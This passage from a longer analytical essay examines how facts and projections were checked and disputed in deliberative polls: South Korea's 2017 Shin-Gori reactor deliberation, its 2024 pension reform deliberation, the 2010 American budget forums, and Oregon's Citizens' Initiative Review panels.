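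| Japanese household electricity prices rose 4% from 2010 to 2014 | They rose 25% | Definition |
| Parents and children describe suffering after Chernobyl | Delete the quotations | Relevance |

The first passage compared 27 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity with 417 of wind and 229 of solar, to argue that renewables were leading the market. The Society cited International Atomic Energy Agency data listing 67 new reactors with a capacity of 54 gigawatts, and said the lower figure left out reactors that were idle for maintenance or licensing. A low figure could also have come from counting only the net increase in capacity. In the same data, total operating capacity rose from about 350 gigawatts in 2000 to 383 in 2015, a gain of only 33, because operators were also closing old reactors. The anti-nuclear side had written "built", which covers all new reactors, so the Society was right about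 this sentence. But 54 gigawatts is still far less than 229 or 417, so the correction hardly affects the argument. A better objection would have been that a gigawatt of reactors generates several times as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of solar panels.

The evacuation times differ because the two calculations are for different evacuations. The 22-hour estimate is for 1.7 million people leaving a 20-kilometre radius, three to a car, with no traffic control. KHNP, the state-run company that operates Korea's reactors, followed American guidance and arrived at 5.5 hours. It assumed that everyone within 10 kilometres would leave, along with a fifth of those between 10 and 16 kilometres away, for a total of 158,000 people. It also assumed that some of them would take buses and trains, and that the police would close roads to other traffic.

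The choice of assumptions determines whether everybody escapes in time, because the anti-nuclear side also said that people would have only 7 hours to get away. The Society called the longer estimate, 22 hours, unreliable and wanted to delete it. The larger evacuation area is not absurd, since Japan evacuated a 20-kilometre zone around the Fukushima plant in 2011, but assuming no traffic control at all seems too pessimistic. An expert who checked only whether the simulation had produced 22 hours would have approved the figure. Printing both estimates with their assumptions would have been more useful.

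The argument about Japanese prices is easier to settle. To show that electricity had not become much more expensive after Japan shut down its reactors, the anti-nuclear side said prices had risen 4 per cent for households and 16 per cent for industry. The Society pointed out that these figures came from converting the prices into dollars at each year's exchange rate. In yen, households paid 20.37 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 25.51 in 2014, an increase of 25 per cent, and industry paid 38 per cent more. The two sets of figures are consistent if the yen lost about a sixth of its value against the dollar. Both are correct, but the yen figures are more relevant because Japanese households pay their bills in yen.

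Electricity had also become more expensive in France, which gets most of its power from reactors. In the same passage, the anti-nuclear side attributed this, without giving a number, to the cost of making reactors safer and dismantling old ones. The Society blamed taxes and levies, including those that subsidise renewable energy. Economists could have examined what caused the increase, and that question mattered more to the argument than the percentages did.

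In the last passage, the anti-nuclear side quoted two people from a book of testimony about Chernobyl by Svetlana Alexievich, the Belarusian writer who won the 2015 Nobel Prize in Literature. One was a nine-year-old boy in such pain that he had asked his mother to let him die. The other was a father who was angry that officials still called the cause of his seven-year-old daughter's death unproven. The Society wanted both quotations removed. It argued that nobody had scientifically proved a link to the accident and that the quotations would spread fear. It also wrongly called the book a novel, although Alexievich worked from interviews.

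The Society had a point about causation. One father's belief can't show that radiation killed his daughter, but readers will naturally think it does, and according to the Society, the quotations went out without a note. But the disagreement was mostly about whether such testimony belongs in a briefing on reactors of a different design in another country. People who think the worst case should dominate the decision will want to know what it is like for a family, while people who think in probabilities will see an appeal to emotion. Fact-checkers could not have resolved this disagreement because it is partly about values.

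### The threat to walk out

The anti-nuclear side thought the committee was favouring its opponents. On 10 September it submitted a new version of its chapter in which, according to the log, more than 40 per cent of the text had changed. The committee rejected it, because two days earlier both sides had agreed not to rewrite chapters that the other side had already seen. From 13 September the anti-nuclear side refused to take part. It said the committee had chosen headings that suited the pro-reactor side and would not let it revise its own text. On the day before the participants' first meeting, it threatened to withdraw altogether.

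In *국민과 시민참여단의 알 권리를 보장하라* (2017), the pro-reactor delegation compared the rewriting to sitting an exam again after seeing the answers. But it accepted the new chapter on 21 September so that the poll could continue. Its annoyance is understandable, since a side that has read its opponent's case can prepare for it. However, a ban on rewriting prevents authors from correcting their mistakes. The organisers could have avoided some of this dispute by letting both sides revise once after exchanging drafts.

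The anti-nuclear side also objected to experts who worked for the state. Lee Heon-seok, a campaigner who had represented that side in the early negotiations, wrote soon afterwards in *President Moon gives up on nuclear phase-out* (2017) that KHNP had exclusive rights to the information about the reactors, so everybody else depended on it for the details. The company's president had told reporters that he would do everything he could to get construction restarted. Researchers from government-funded institutes spoke for the pro-reactor side, although the government had said it was leaving the decision to the citizens.

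Lee's point about information matters for checking numbers because, if only KHNP held the data on its reactors, a panel of experts would have had to check many of the figures against the company's own records. One of the Society's press contacts worked at a state-funded institute and spoke for the pro-reactor side in the first session of the October forum.

The pro-reactor side answered that Korea's nuclear industry consists mostly of public companies and government-funded institutes, so a ban would leave it with almost no speakers. It warned that without these experts it would have to cancel or postpone several public debates. On 20 September the committee asked two ministries to stop KHNP and the institutes from campaigning, but on 2 October it ruled that no law prevented the institutes' researchers from giving their opinions. It added that agreeing with one side was no reason to exclude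 an expert. The ruling is sensible, but it didn't give the campaigners access to the data or the staff to analyse them.

Supporters of the reactors also believed the state was against them. *An unfair conclusion*, an editorial in the Korea JoongAng Daily, which had also published Fishkin, accused the government of a methodical campaign to stop the reactors. Both complaints had some basis, because the president wanted to phase out nuclear power while the state's power company and research institutes wanted to expand it.

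### Two demands for fact-checking

Both sides said they wanted more fact-checking. The pro-reactor side asked for a fact-check committee as early as 3 August, in the Korean Nuclear Society's *공론화위원회 산하에 팩트체크위원회 구성해야* (2017). The committee would work under the organisers and check the claims each side made during the deliberation. On the anti-nuclear side, Kim Hyung-geun, an environmentalist from Ulsan who monitored the deliberation, said afterwards that the government should have supplied information and checked the facts itself. His reason was that the nuclear industry had so much more knowledge and power than its critics.

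The two sides disagreed, however, about who should check the facts. When the committee set up its expert panel in September, the pro-reactor side proposed twelve names and the anti-nuclear side opposed the whole arrangement. If most specialists in reactor safety have worked for the industry, a panel chosen for expertise will look partisan to the industry's critics.

A fact-check committee would have been useful. Shortly before the forum, the Korean Nuclear Society's *신고리 5,6호기 건설중단 측 동영상자료 6강 오류 심각* (2017) listed 14 alleged errors in one of the anti-nuclear videos. One was the claim that Korea had paid the American firm Bechtel 3 trillion won out of its earnings from reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The Society said the real figure was 30 billion won, a hundredth of that amount. An accountant with access to the contracts could have settled the dispute quickly.

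Other items on the list are less straightforward. The video said that any dose of radiation raises cancer risk in proportion to its size, citing the US National Academy of Sciences. The Society replied that a United Nations committee had found no confirmed increase below 100 millisieverts. As with low doses of dioxin, both statements can be right, because a small increase is very hard to detect. The video also gave 1,368 as the death toll of the Fukushima accident, a figure the Society said the Japanese government had rejected. The toll depends on whether it includes people who died from the strain of evacuation. The JoongAng editorial reported the claim as 1,368 people killed by contamination, but according to the Society's own summary, the video had said that nobody could determine how many died from radiation.

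The questions that the Society had wanted a committee to check in August were harder still, because they were about projections. They included whether a nuclear phase-out would raise electricity bills, how many jobs renewable energy would create and what each source of power would cost in future. In the sourcebook, for example, the anti-nuclear side wrote that South Korea could cancel its new reactors, close many old plants and still have 22 per cent more generating capacity than it would need in 2030. The Society said the country would be 3 per cent short. It used an older government forecast of demand, while its opponents used a more recent official announcement. Fact-checkers can explain such a difference and say which forecast is more plausible, but they can't confirm either one in advance. Organisers of a 2024 deliberation on pensions had a similar problem.

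The participants could do little checking of their own. One of them, Cho Won-young, described the weekend in Hankyoreh's *나는 신고리 5·6호기 공론조사 시민참여단입니다* (2017). He assumed that both sides' experts were telling the truth, because otherwise the exercise seemed pointless to him. The organisers cut the 48 groups' questions down to ten for each side, and the experts had a minute or two for each answer. Cho found the process fair but the hour of group discussion too short. Many others also complained about the lack of time, partly because the groups spent a good deal of the hour drafting their questions.

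### Finish these, then build fewer

In the final survey, 59.5 per cent of participants supported completing the reactors and 40.5 per cent opposed it. But 53.2 per cent also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, as NucNet's *Construction set to resume as South Korea commission votes in favour* (2017) reported. Moon accepted the recommendation two days later. Construction resumed, and he kept his policy of planning no further reactors.

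The sourcebook, the lectures and the weekend had little net effect on the balance between the two sides, though some individuals must have changed their minds. In the telephone survey before the deliberation, according to the newspaper editorial *‘신고리 재개’ 결론, 脫원전도 과감히 정리를* (2017), 36.6 per cent wanted to resume construction and 27.6 per cent wanted to stop it. More than a third had not taken a side. Among those who had, 57 per cent were for the reactors, which is close to the final result. Support for the reactors eventually rose by 23 points, but the undecided had divided in much the same proportions as everybody else.

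Opinion on the long-run question moved more. In the telephone survey, people who wanted to keep or expand nuclear power led those who wanted to reduce it by 4.8 points. By the last survey, those who wanted to reduce it led by 8 points. The Korean Nuclear Society objected in *정부의 에너지전환(탈원전) 로드맵 발표에 대한 한국원자력학회 성명서* that the government had set up the committee to decide only about two reactors, and that the majority for reduction had appeared only in the last survey. The first objection is reasonable, but the second is odd because the last survey is supposed to be the one that counts in a deliberative poll.

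Some critics saw the two answers as contradictory. A supporter of the phase-out, writing in The Dissolve in December 2017, blamed the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something because one has already spent money on it. The writer also cited the criticism that asking both questions together invited people to choose a comfortable middle position. The telephone survey may have encouraged the sunk cost fallacy, since its listed reasons for resuming construction included a loss of 2.8 trillion won if the project stopped.

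Participants could consistently support finishing the reactors and want less nuclear power, though they may well have reasoned badly about the money already spent. A reactor that is more than a quarter built costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, and some of the loss from cancelling might be compensation that the government would still have to pay. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, offers a similar reading, in which participants wanted less nuclear power, doubted that renewable energy could replace it immediately and chose what seemed practical for the time being.

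Safety was the participants' highest priority, averaging 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who voted to finish the reactors presumably thought them safe enough. That judgment is a mixed claim, and its factual part depended heavily on claims about things like containment buildings and cooling systems. Many of those claims contained no numbers, so no neutral reviewer checked them.

### What ordinary people know

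In *Public Deliberation on South Korean Nuclear Power Plants*, Kim, Kim and Song used the official white paper, academic articles and interviews to study what the various people involved meant by "lay knowledge". The phrase can mean ordinary citizens' ability to learn what experts tell them, or it can mean what people know from their own lives and experts don't, such as what it is like to live beside a reactor. They point out that these are different things, although discussions of public participation often treat them as the same. They conclude that the way people talked about lay knowledge both empowered and disempowered citizens.

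In interviews, one participant compared the deliberation to studying for a test and thought the surveys were meant to show how much people had improved. Another was uncomfortable that a local man had sat on a panel with the experts, even though he had come to answer questions and had not presented himself as an expert. The man's relatives had suffered from cancer and autism, and he had won a court ruling against the nuclear plant near their home.

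The Society had reacted to the Chernobyl testimony in much the same way. A process that officially confirms only figures gives expert knowledge a standing that personal experience can't get. Personal experience counted for more in the small groups, at least for Cho, who was impressed by an elderly farmer's account of using renewable energy and by a man from Busan who had visited a nuclear plant.

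### Japan in 2012

Five years earlier, the Japanese government had held a deliberative poll on whether nuclear power should supply none, 15 per cent or 20 to 25 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for none rose from 32.6 per cent to 41.1 per cent after participants had received the background materials, and to 46.7 per cent after the forum. More than half of the increase therefore came before the discussions began. The materials may have caused that early rise, but so may the news, since the Fukushima accident had happened only the year before.

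Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, compares the two polls. Japan's sample was much less representative than Korea's, its government was less committed to following the result, and the opposing interest groups had no part in the process. There is only weak evidence that the Korean nuclear industry won because it was allowed to write a chapter, since the two governments asked about different things. Japan's participants were choosing a long-term policy, while the Koreans had to decide what to do with two partly built reactors. On long-term policy, where the two polls are most comparable, the Koreans also moved towards less nuclear power, even though half of the advocacy they had read came from the industry's side.

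## Fiscal projections in South Korea and the United States

Forecasts caused some of the disputes in the Shin-Gori poll, but a debate about pensions depends almost entirely on them. In 2024 South Korea's National Assembly asked a sample of citizens how to reform the national pension. Official forecasters expected its fund to run out in 2055. Critics who prioritised the fund's finances complained that the organisers had presented the long-run deficits of the two main plans as expert opinion rather than information.

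A deliberation committee under parliament's special committee on pension reform ran the exercise. *Determinants of Preferences for Pension Reform Objectives* (Han and Oh, 2025) reports that 10,063 people answered a telephone survey, and the committee selected 550 of them by sex, age, region and opinion on pension reform. They studied a booklet and online lectures for three weeks and then attended four forums, and 492 of them answered the final survey.

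### The two plans

Employees and employers each paid half of a contribution worth 9 per cent of wages. The income replacement rate, the pension as a share of a person's average income while contributing, was due to settle at 40 per cent. Plan 1 would raise contributions to 13 per cent and the replacement rate to 50 per cent. Plan 2 would raise contributions to 12 per cent and keep the replacement rate at 40 per cent.

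For someone who earns an average wage, say 3 million won a month, over a full 40-year career, Plan 1 would cost 30,000 won more a month than Plan 2, with the employer paying half. It would also provide 300,000 won more a month in retirement, so its appeal is easy to understand.

The committee surveyed the citizens three times. The results below come from Asia Business Daily's *56% of Citizen Delegates Support Income Guarantee*.

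| Survey | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March, before any study | 36.9% | 44.8% | 18.3% |
| 13 April, after three weeks of private study | 50.8% | 38.8% | 10.4% |
| 21 April, after the four forums | 56.0% | 42.6% | 1.4% |

Plan 1 gained 19 points, 14 of them before the first forum, so the materials may have mattered more than anything the experts said in person. But the opposition Democratic Party, which supported Plan 1, won South Korea's general election by a wide margin on 10 April, three days before the second survey.

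Representatives of workers, employers, the self-employed, young people and pensioners had worked out the options beforehand from drafts by eleven experts. In late 2023 another group of experts had given parliament two proposals that were much further apart. Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Pension Advisory Committee Reveals Reform Plan Delaying Depletion* reported that the proposal that put the fund's finances first would have kept it going for 16 more years, and the one that put retirement income first for 7. The higher of the two contribution rates was 15 per cent. By the time the citizens voted, the cautious plan had a contribution rate of only 12 per cent and would have kept the fund going just one year longer than the other plan.

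### One year apart

The fund would run out at almost the same time under both plans, but their effects after that would be very different. The last two rows show how each plan would change the cumulative deficit, which is the sum of the yearly shortfalls up to 2093.

| | Existing system | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund runs out | 2055 | 2061 | 2062 |
| Contribution rate needed in 2078 to pay that year's pensions | 35% | 43.2% | about 35% |
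| Change in cumulative deficit, parliament's budget office | – | +702 trillion won | −1,970 trillion won |
| Change in cumulative deficit, welfare ministry | – | +1,004 trillion won | −4,598 trillion won |

Timing explains most of this. A higher replacement rate applies to the years people work after a reform, so the fund would collect the extra contributions right away and pay most of the extra pensions decades later. By about 2061, when the fund runs out, large numbers of people who have spent most of their careers under the new rate would be retiring. Workers would then have to pay for each year's pensions as they fall due. Plan 2 doesn't change that cost because it doesn't change the pensions.

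Yoo Kyung-joon, a lawmaker from the ruling People Power Party, compared the plans using a rule of thumb. In Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Kyung-jun*, he said that one extra point of contributions pays for about two extra points of replacement. Plan 1's ten extra points of replacement would therefore need five points of contributions, but the plan raises only four, which leaves the system one point worse off. Yoo called Plan 1 a "deterioration". Plan 2 leaves the system three points better off.

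So the two dates are accurate, but a participant who knew only them would have been badly misled about what the better pension costs.

### Information or expert opinion

Kim Yeon-myeong, a professor of social welfare who sat on the deliberation committee, replied that the materials did include the cost data. They showed what pensions would cost each year under a higher replacement rate if workers paid for them as they fell due.

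Kim's reply has some merit. Participants could subtract the 13 per cent of wages that people would pay under Plan 1 from the 43.2 per cent that pensions would cost in 2078, and find a shortfall of about 30 per cent. Under Plan 2 the shortfall is 23 per cent. People can compare these percentages with their own payslips, whereas hardly anyone can picture 702 trillion won. But the participants had to do the subtraction themselves, and they had seven topics to study in three weeks. Kim's reply also doesn't explain why the committee treated the totals as opinion.

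The totals can reasonably be called opinion, because they depend on assumptions about births, wages and employment over the next seventy years, and on the year in which the forecast ends. In the slides *연금개혁 어떻게 하면 제대로 할 수 있을까?*, Yun Suk-myung (2024), a pension researcher who wants tighter finances, objects that a seventy-year forecast counts most of what today's young members will pay in but leaves out much of what they will later receive. The objection implies that the real deficits are larger than the published ones.

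Whether the pension has a "deficit" depends on which revenue is counted. *Is National Pension Finance Separate From Government finance?*, a 2024 paper in a Korean social policy journal, challenges the premise that the pension must be funded only by contributions and investment returns. If parliament decided to pay part of the cost from general taxes, as it does for schools, the same spending would no longer appear as a shortfall in the pension fund, though it would still have to be paid for. The law refers to fiscal balance but sets no clear target, so it doesn't help decide how large a shortfall is too large. Shin Hwa-yeon, in *공적연금 재정계산 현황과 과제*, thinks this is why every debate focuses on the depletion date and the size of the deficit.

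However, both agencies agreed that Plan 1 would increase the long-run deficit and Plan 2 would reduce it, so the materials could have included this as information. The organisers had already accepted one projection as fact. Han and Oh list the expected depletion date among the subjects of the survey's ten knowledge questions, so an answer about a forecast could be marked right or wrong. Participants' average score on the ten questions rose from 4.1 to 7.6.

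The depletion date is a safer forecast than the deficits because it is only thirty years ahead. Lee Kang-gu (2024), in *국민연금구조개혁방안*, separately projected that the fund would run out in 2054 under the existing system, a year earlier than the government projected. Lee also estimated that contributions would eventually have to reach 34.9 per cent without state support, almost exactly the official figure. The deficits' greater uncertainty is a reason to print them as a range, but they are still the same kind of forecast as the date.

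The make-up of the expert team may explain the committee's decision. The team had equal numbers of advisers who favoured higher pensions and advisers who favoured sound finances, and they produced the learning materials together. They were unlikely to agree on a figure that half of them considered misleading. The committee could have printed it anyway, with its assumptions and the objections beside it, as the two sides at Shin-Gori had agreed to do.

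### Why the two agencies disagree

The budget office put the difference between the plans at 2,672 trillion won, and the ministry put it at 5,602 trillion, about twice as much. Asia Business Daily reported the ministry's figures on 30 April, about a week after the budget office's, and did not explain the discrepancy.

The figures rule out some explanations, because both sets run to 2093 and show the fund running out in 2061 under Plan 1 and 2062 under Plan 2. The agencies therefore probably agreed fairly closely about the next four decades.

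Yoo's rule of thumb is another clue. The following calculation assumes that a point of contributions saves the same amount under either plan. In the budget office's figures, Plan 2's three points save 1,970 trillion won, or 657 trillion each. Plan 1's four points should then save 2,627 trillion, but the deficit rises by 702 trillion, so the ten extra points of replacement must cost 3,329 trillion, or 333 trillion each. One point of contributions therefore pays for 1.97 points of replacement, or 2.15 using the ministry's figures.

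The agencies thus seem to have agreed about the trade-off between contributions and pensions and to have differed mainly in the size of all their totals. Stating the totals in different years' prices could produce this pattern. With annual inflation of 2 per cent, a trillion won in 2090 buys what 270 billion won buys today, so totals are much smaller when forecasters convert future won into today's money. Different forecasts of wages or of the number of workers could also contribute. Either way, readers can't interpret a total in won unless they know which year's prices it uses.

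In a separate question, 80.4 per cent of the citizens supported raising the maximum age for compulsory contributions from 59 to 64. The ministry estimated that, with this change, Plan 1 would increase the cumulative deficit by 5,676 trillion won instead of 1,004 trillion, and Plan 2 would reduce it by only 833 trillion. Extra years of membership add to the deficit because members get back more than they pay in. Raising the age would therefore affect the deficit nearly as much as the choice between the plans, but the ministry gave parliament these combined estimates only after the vote.

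### What the fund will earn

The ministry assumed that the fund would earn 4.5 per cent a year. Jung Tae-ho, a Democratic Party lawmaker, pointed out that the fund had earned an average of 5.92 per cent between 1998 and 2023, and suspected the government of wanting to make the citizens' choice look bad. Jung also complained that such estimates had never included the cumulative deficit before. The vice minister replied that people had been discussing it all along.

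Small differences in annual returns matter over long periods. With no money going in or out, 1,000 trillion won, roughly the size of the fund in 2024, would grow over thirty years to 3,750 trillion at 4.5 per cent and 5,600 trillion at 5.92 per cent.

The past average is a doubtful guide, however, because it starts in 1998, when Korean interest rates were unusually high. Choosing a figure also involves inductive risk: if the forecast is too low, today's workers pay more than necessary, and if it is too high, their children have to make up the shortfall. Events since then have favoured Jung, although two years of good returns are weak evidence about the next seventy. By June 2026 the fund held more than 1,500 trillion won, according to Financial News (2026), whereas at 4.5 per cent a year it would have earned only about 100 trillion in that time.

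A higher return would probably not have changed which plan was cheaper in the long run. It would have helped both funds last longer, but Plan 1 would still have promised ten more points of pension for one more point of contributions.

### "Income guarantee" and "fiscal stability"

Politicians and newspapers called Plan 1 the income guarantee plan and Plan 2 the fiscal stability plan. Yoon Chang-hyun, another ruling-party lawmaker, thought these names unfair. To him, "fiscal stability" suggested a sacrifice for the country, while "income guarantee" suggested concern for the individual. The popular nicknames, "pay more, receive more" for Plan 1 and "pay more, receive the same" for Plan 2, also made Plan 2 sound less attractive. Yoo preferred to describe Plan 1 as paying a little more and receiving more than that.

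Han and Oh note that the committee left both official names out of the survey. The committee still stated a purpose for each plan, describing Plan 1 as meant to strengthen security in old age "and sustainability", and Plan 2 as taking account of the fund's stability and the burden on future generations. Participants had no doubt heard the names elsewhere by then, and nobody tested other names on a comparison group, so we can't tell how much the names mattered.

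The purposes are open to dispute too. Plan 1 makes the pension more sustainable if sustainability means keeping the fund going until 2061, but less sustainable if it means reducing the long-run deficit. Supporters of both plans claimed to be protecting future generations and used projections to support the claim. At the forum on 14 April, covered by Asia Business Daily, Nam Chan-seop, a social welfare professor who supported Plan 1, argued that people now in their thirties would be less of a burden in old age if they received 1 million won a month instead of 660,000. Seok Jae-eun, a professor who supported Plan 2, argued that a larger fund would earn more and so limit later increases in contributions.

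Critics suspected that the panel included too few young people, and Yoon added that teenagers had no say. Of the 438 participants whom Han and Oh analysed, 11 per cent were under 30 and 32 per cent were 60 or over. However, age made no statistically significant difference to participants' preferences, either before or after the deliberation.

### Self-interest and ideology

To find out what did make a difference, Han and Oh compared the first and last surveys, looking for people who gave consistent answers to two questions. One was about the two plans and the other was about the basic pension, a tax-funded payment to 70 per cent of older people. The share of the sample choosing the more generous option on both questions rose from 19 to 37 per cent, while the share choosing the thriftier option on both rose from 21 to 26 per cent.

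Before the deliberation, people's circumstances helped predict who wanted the more generous system. The odds were about half as high for women as for men, and a third as high for the self-employed as for regular employees. Han and Oh had expected this, because women and the self-employed tend to have shorter or less secure pension records and may feel the higher contributions more. After the deliberation, none of these differences was statistically significant, but political ideology was a significant predictor. Each step towards the progressive end of a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting the more generous system by 1.6.

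Some self-interest remained. In the last survey, women's odds of preferring the thriftier system were almost twice those of men, although there had been no clear difference before. The estimated effect of being a woman on support for the generous system fell by more than half, which suggests that self-interest weakened, but the sample was so small that chance could explain the change.

The rise of ideology has two possible explanations. Participants may have followed the parties, which were fighting over the issue in public, or experts who presented it as a contest between two camps. Or they may have learned enough to see which plan fitted their values, which is roughly the purpose of a deliberative poll. Han and Oh lean towards the first explanation and call the result polarisation. The survey can't separate the two, because participants who had merely followed their party would give much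 the same answers as those who had thought the issue through.

### The government's survey and the 2025 reform

The citizens' vote didn't bind parliament, which failed to agree on a reform before its term ended in May 2024. In August, the welfare ministry commissioned an online survey of 2,810 pension scheme members about the ministry's own ideas. Democratic Party lawmaker Jeon Jin-sook later compared the questionnaire with an earlier draft, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Pension Reform Survey' Questions Distorted to Suit Government's Agenda*.

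The draft introduced the pension as a system that "protects citizens and alleviates poverty". The final version dropped this and added that the fund would probably run out around 2055. The draft also explained that an automatic adjustment mechanism could reduce benefits when the number of contributors fell, but the final version said only that pension amounts "are automatically adjusted annually". The National Pension Research Institute, which carried out the survey, had estimated in a report that such a mechanism would cut lifetime benefits by about 17 per cent, but the ministry's questionnaire didn't include this estimate.

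Jeon called this manipulation. The draft wasn't neutral either, since its opening reads like an advertisement for the pension. The depletion date is relevant, but people asked to approve an adjustment mechanism need to know that it would probably make their pensions smaller. This omission is harder to defend than anything in the deliberation materials, because participants in the deliberation could at least hear the other side's experts.

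In March 2025 parliament set contributions at 13 per cent and the replacement rate at 43 per cent. By Yoo's rule of thumb, the new law leaves the system two and a half points better off, which is much closer to Plan 2 than to the plan the citizens chose. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Reforming Korea's national pension system* (2025), the fund should now last until 2064. In a Gallup Korea poll that month, 38 per cent supported the law and 41 per cent opposed it. Among people in their twenties and thirties, 60 per cent opposed it.

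The parties were still arguing about the depletion date a month later. In Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Pension Committee Divided Over 'Fund Depletion' Issue*, the Democratic lawmaker Kang Sunwoo called talk of depletion a "fear-mongering frame" because the state could keep paying pensions in other ways after the fund ran out. The state could do that, so the cost of those pensions in 2078 matters more than the depletion date.

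Before the deliberation began, supporters of higher pensions had been the suspicious ones. In January 2024 Pension Action, a coalition of unions and civic groups, worried in *국회 연금특위 공론화 추진, 우려가 크다* that parliament had already settled on a conclusion and was using the citizens to justify it. The coalition welcomed the result in April.

### The American budget forums of 2010

Critics of a similar exercise in the United States complained that the organisers had overemphasised the federal deficit. AmericaSpeaks, a non-partisan organisation that ran large public meetings, held the "Our Budget, Our Economy" forums on one day in June 2010. President Obama had appointed a bipartisan commission to propose ways of reducing the deficit, and the commission wanted to know what the public thought.

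*Introduction to Deliberation, democracy, and civic forums* (Karpowitz and Raphael, 2014) describes a day when more than 3,000 people in 19 communities read briefing materials that AmericaSpeaks had drafted with a committee of 30 budget experts of varied political views. Participants heard short presentations by Republican and Democratic officials, then met in small groups. Each group had to choose from more than 40 tax increases and spending cuts and agree on a package that would halve the deficit within 15 years. Afterwards, each participant could put together their own package.

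Critics objected before the forums began. The United States was just coming out of a deep recession, and several commentators thought the government should be spending more. One predicted that the materials would "virtually guarantee" support for big cuts to Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Lawrence Jacobs also published a critique in advance, which carried more weight because both had written books on the value of public deliberation.

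Page and Jacobs doubted that the participants would represent the country, and asked the organisers to disclose how they had recruited them. They also thought the results would depend heavily on what the participants were told. According to a summary on Good Authority, a political science site, they argued that organisers can choose which arguments to present, offer a narrow "spectrum from A to B", or lend authority to misleading claims. They pointed out that in ordinary polls Americans were much more worried about jobs and growth than about the deficit.

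These worries were more pressing because one of the funders, the foundation of Peter G. Peterson, a former investment banker and commerce secretary, existed largely to draw attention to the national debt. AmericaSpeaks organised the forums, however, and the MacArthur and Kellogg foundations, which had no such campaign, also paid for them. Good Authority therefore went too far when it treated the forums as the Peterson foundation's own project and said it was more useful to see them as an attempt to influence public opinion than to measure it. Even so, participants who were given a deficit target could not tell which funder, if any, had wanted it included.

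The 30 experts did not protect against this problem. They could check whether a tax increase would raise as much as the booklet claimed, and a politically mixed committee is well suited to that. But whether to halve the deficit also depends on a value judgment. "The deficit is too high" is a mixed claim, which combines a projection of future borrowing with a judgment about how much debt is acceptable and how else the money could be used. The organisers made the target part of the task, so they settled whether to halve the deficit before anyone had discussed it.

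The critics' point about the recession was weaker, because the target didn't rule out a stimulus. A government can borrow more this year and still halve its deficit over 15 years.

### What the participants chose

Participants overwhelmingly preferred to strengthen Social Security by taxing high earners more, and the predicted cuts didn't happen. At the time, workers paid the Social Security tax only on their first $106,800 of income. Conservatives and moderates became much more willing to cut defence spending, and liberals became more willing to accept a 5 per cent cut in the projected growth of health spending. A majority also wanted the government to spend more in the short term to help the economy, even if that increased the deficit.

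Some participants demanded and got an extra option, under which the government would provide health insurance for everyone to reduce health spending without reducing benefits.

AmericaSpeaks could cite several findings in answer to its critics. Carolyn Lukensmeyer, its president, reported that more than half of the groups agreed on packages that fell short of the target, and that 91 per cent of participants were satisfied with the discussions. An outside evaluation found that the participants were fairly representative in income, age, ethnicity and party, and that 73 per cent considered the meeting fair and unbiased. Karpowitz and Raphael, who favour such forums and want to strengthen them, conclude that there is no good evidence of manipulation.

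The cruder accusation, that the organisers steered participants towards cutting pensions, fails because participants voted to tax the rich instead. It is less clear why some groups missed the target. Karpowitz and Raphael suggest that those participants had other priorities and didn't feel bound by the target, but some groups may have run out of cuts that all their members could accept.

The packages that participants put together on their own corresponded closely to their political views, much as Korean citizens' preferences did after deliberation. The groups' joint packages depended less on how liberal or conservative their members were, possibly because the groups had to agree, which the Korean citizens never had to do.

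None of this shows how the target itself affected participants' choices. Participants who missed it may still have cut more than they would have if nobody had mentioned the deficit. The organisers could have tested this by giving half of the groups the same menu with no target, or with a target for jobs.

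## Oregon's ballot-measure panels, where citizens write the facts

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen randomly chosen voters study a proposed law and write one page about it for other voters. By contrast, AmericaSpeaks and its experts drafted the budget materials before any participant saw them.

Oregonians can put their own proposed laws to a statewide vote, and much of what voters hear about these measures comes from the two campaigns. The legislature created a citizens' review of ballot measures in 2009 to give voters a better source. Healthy Democracy, a non-profit organisation that ran all the early panels, selects registered voters who together resemble the electorate in age, party, education and other traits. Each panel meets for four or five days and writes a one-page Citizens' Statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.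 In *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (2015), Gastil, Knobloch and Richards found that 36 per cent of Oregon voters read a statement before voting in 2014.

Nobody edits the page that the citizens write for the voters' pamphlet. The pamphlet also contains an official explanation of each measure, which two supporters, two opponents and a fifth member write. According to the Oregon Secretary of State, the state supreme court can change that explanation on appeal.

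### How a campaign's claim becomes a finding

A Citizens' Statement contains "key findings" about the measure, followed by arguments for and against it. In 2010 and 2012 the panels wrote the findings from scratch, after questioning both campaigns and some neutral witnesses. Two dozen people can't easily edit a sentence together, so a few volunteers often drafted the findings.

In 2014 Healthy Democracy cut the panels from five days to four, dropped most of the neutral witnesses and gave the panelists a list of claims to start from. In most cases the campaigns had written these claims. The panelists looked for claims that contradicted each other and turned the contradictions into questions. Both campaigns answered in the same sessions, so each could challenge the other immediately. The panelists then sorted the claims by strength and reliability, edited them and chose about ten. Each finding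 needed a supermajority. According to the 2010 and 2012 statements, at least 19 of the 24 panelists agreed with each key finding.

This procedure saved time but gave the campaigns considerable influence over the wording. Panelists often ranked the claims before they could edit them, so an important point could be dropped because a campaign had worded it badly or got a number wrong.

In earlier panels, supporters and opponents of the measure each wrote the arguments for their own side. In 2014 the organisers assigned panelists to a side at random. Researchers who watched thought the writers became less concerned with beating the other side and more with what voters needed to know.

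The findings and the arguments still overlapped. In the 2014 statement on food labelling, three of the five arguments against the measure also appear almost word for word as findings. An argument can reasonably rest on an agreed fact, but Oregon voters could not tell when a finding had begun as a campaign's claim. Readers of the Korean reactor sourcebook, by contrast, could see which side had written a chapter.

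### The panel on genetically modified food

Measure 92 would have required labels on packaged food with genetically engineered ingredients. Twenty panelists reviewed it in Salem in August 2014, and the sessions went badly. The facilitators departed from the agenda. At some points neither they nor the panelists knew whether a vote would select claims for editing or put them straight into the statement. The panel had to stay late to finish.

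The Citizens' Initiative Review (2021) archive has the full text. Its findings on Measure 92 include claims of very different kinds.

| Words in the finding | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules "do not apply to alcoholic beverages" | Factual | Reading the measure |
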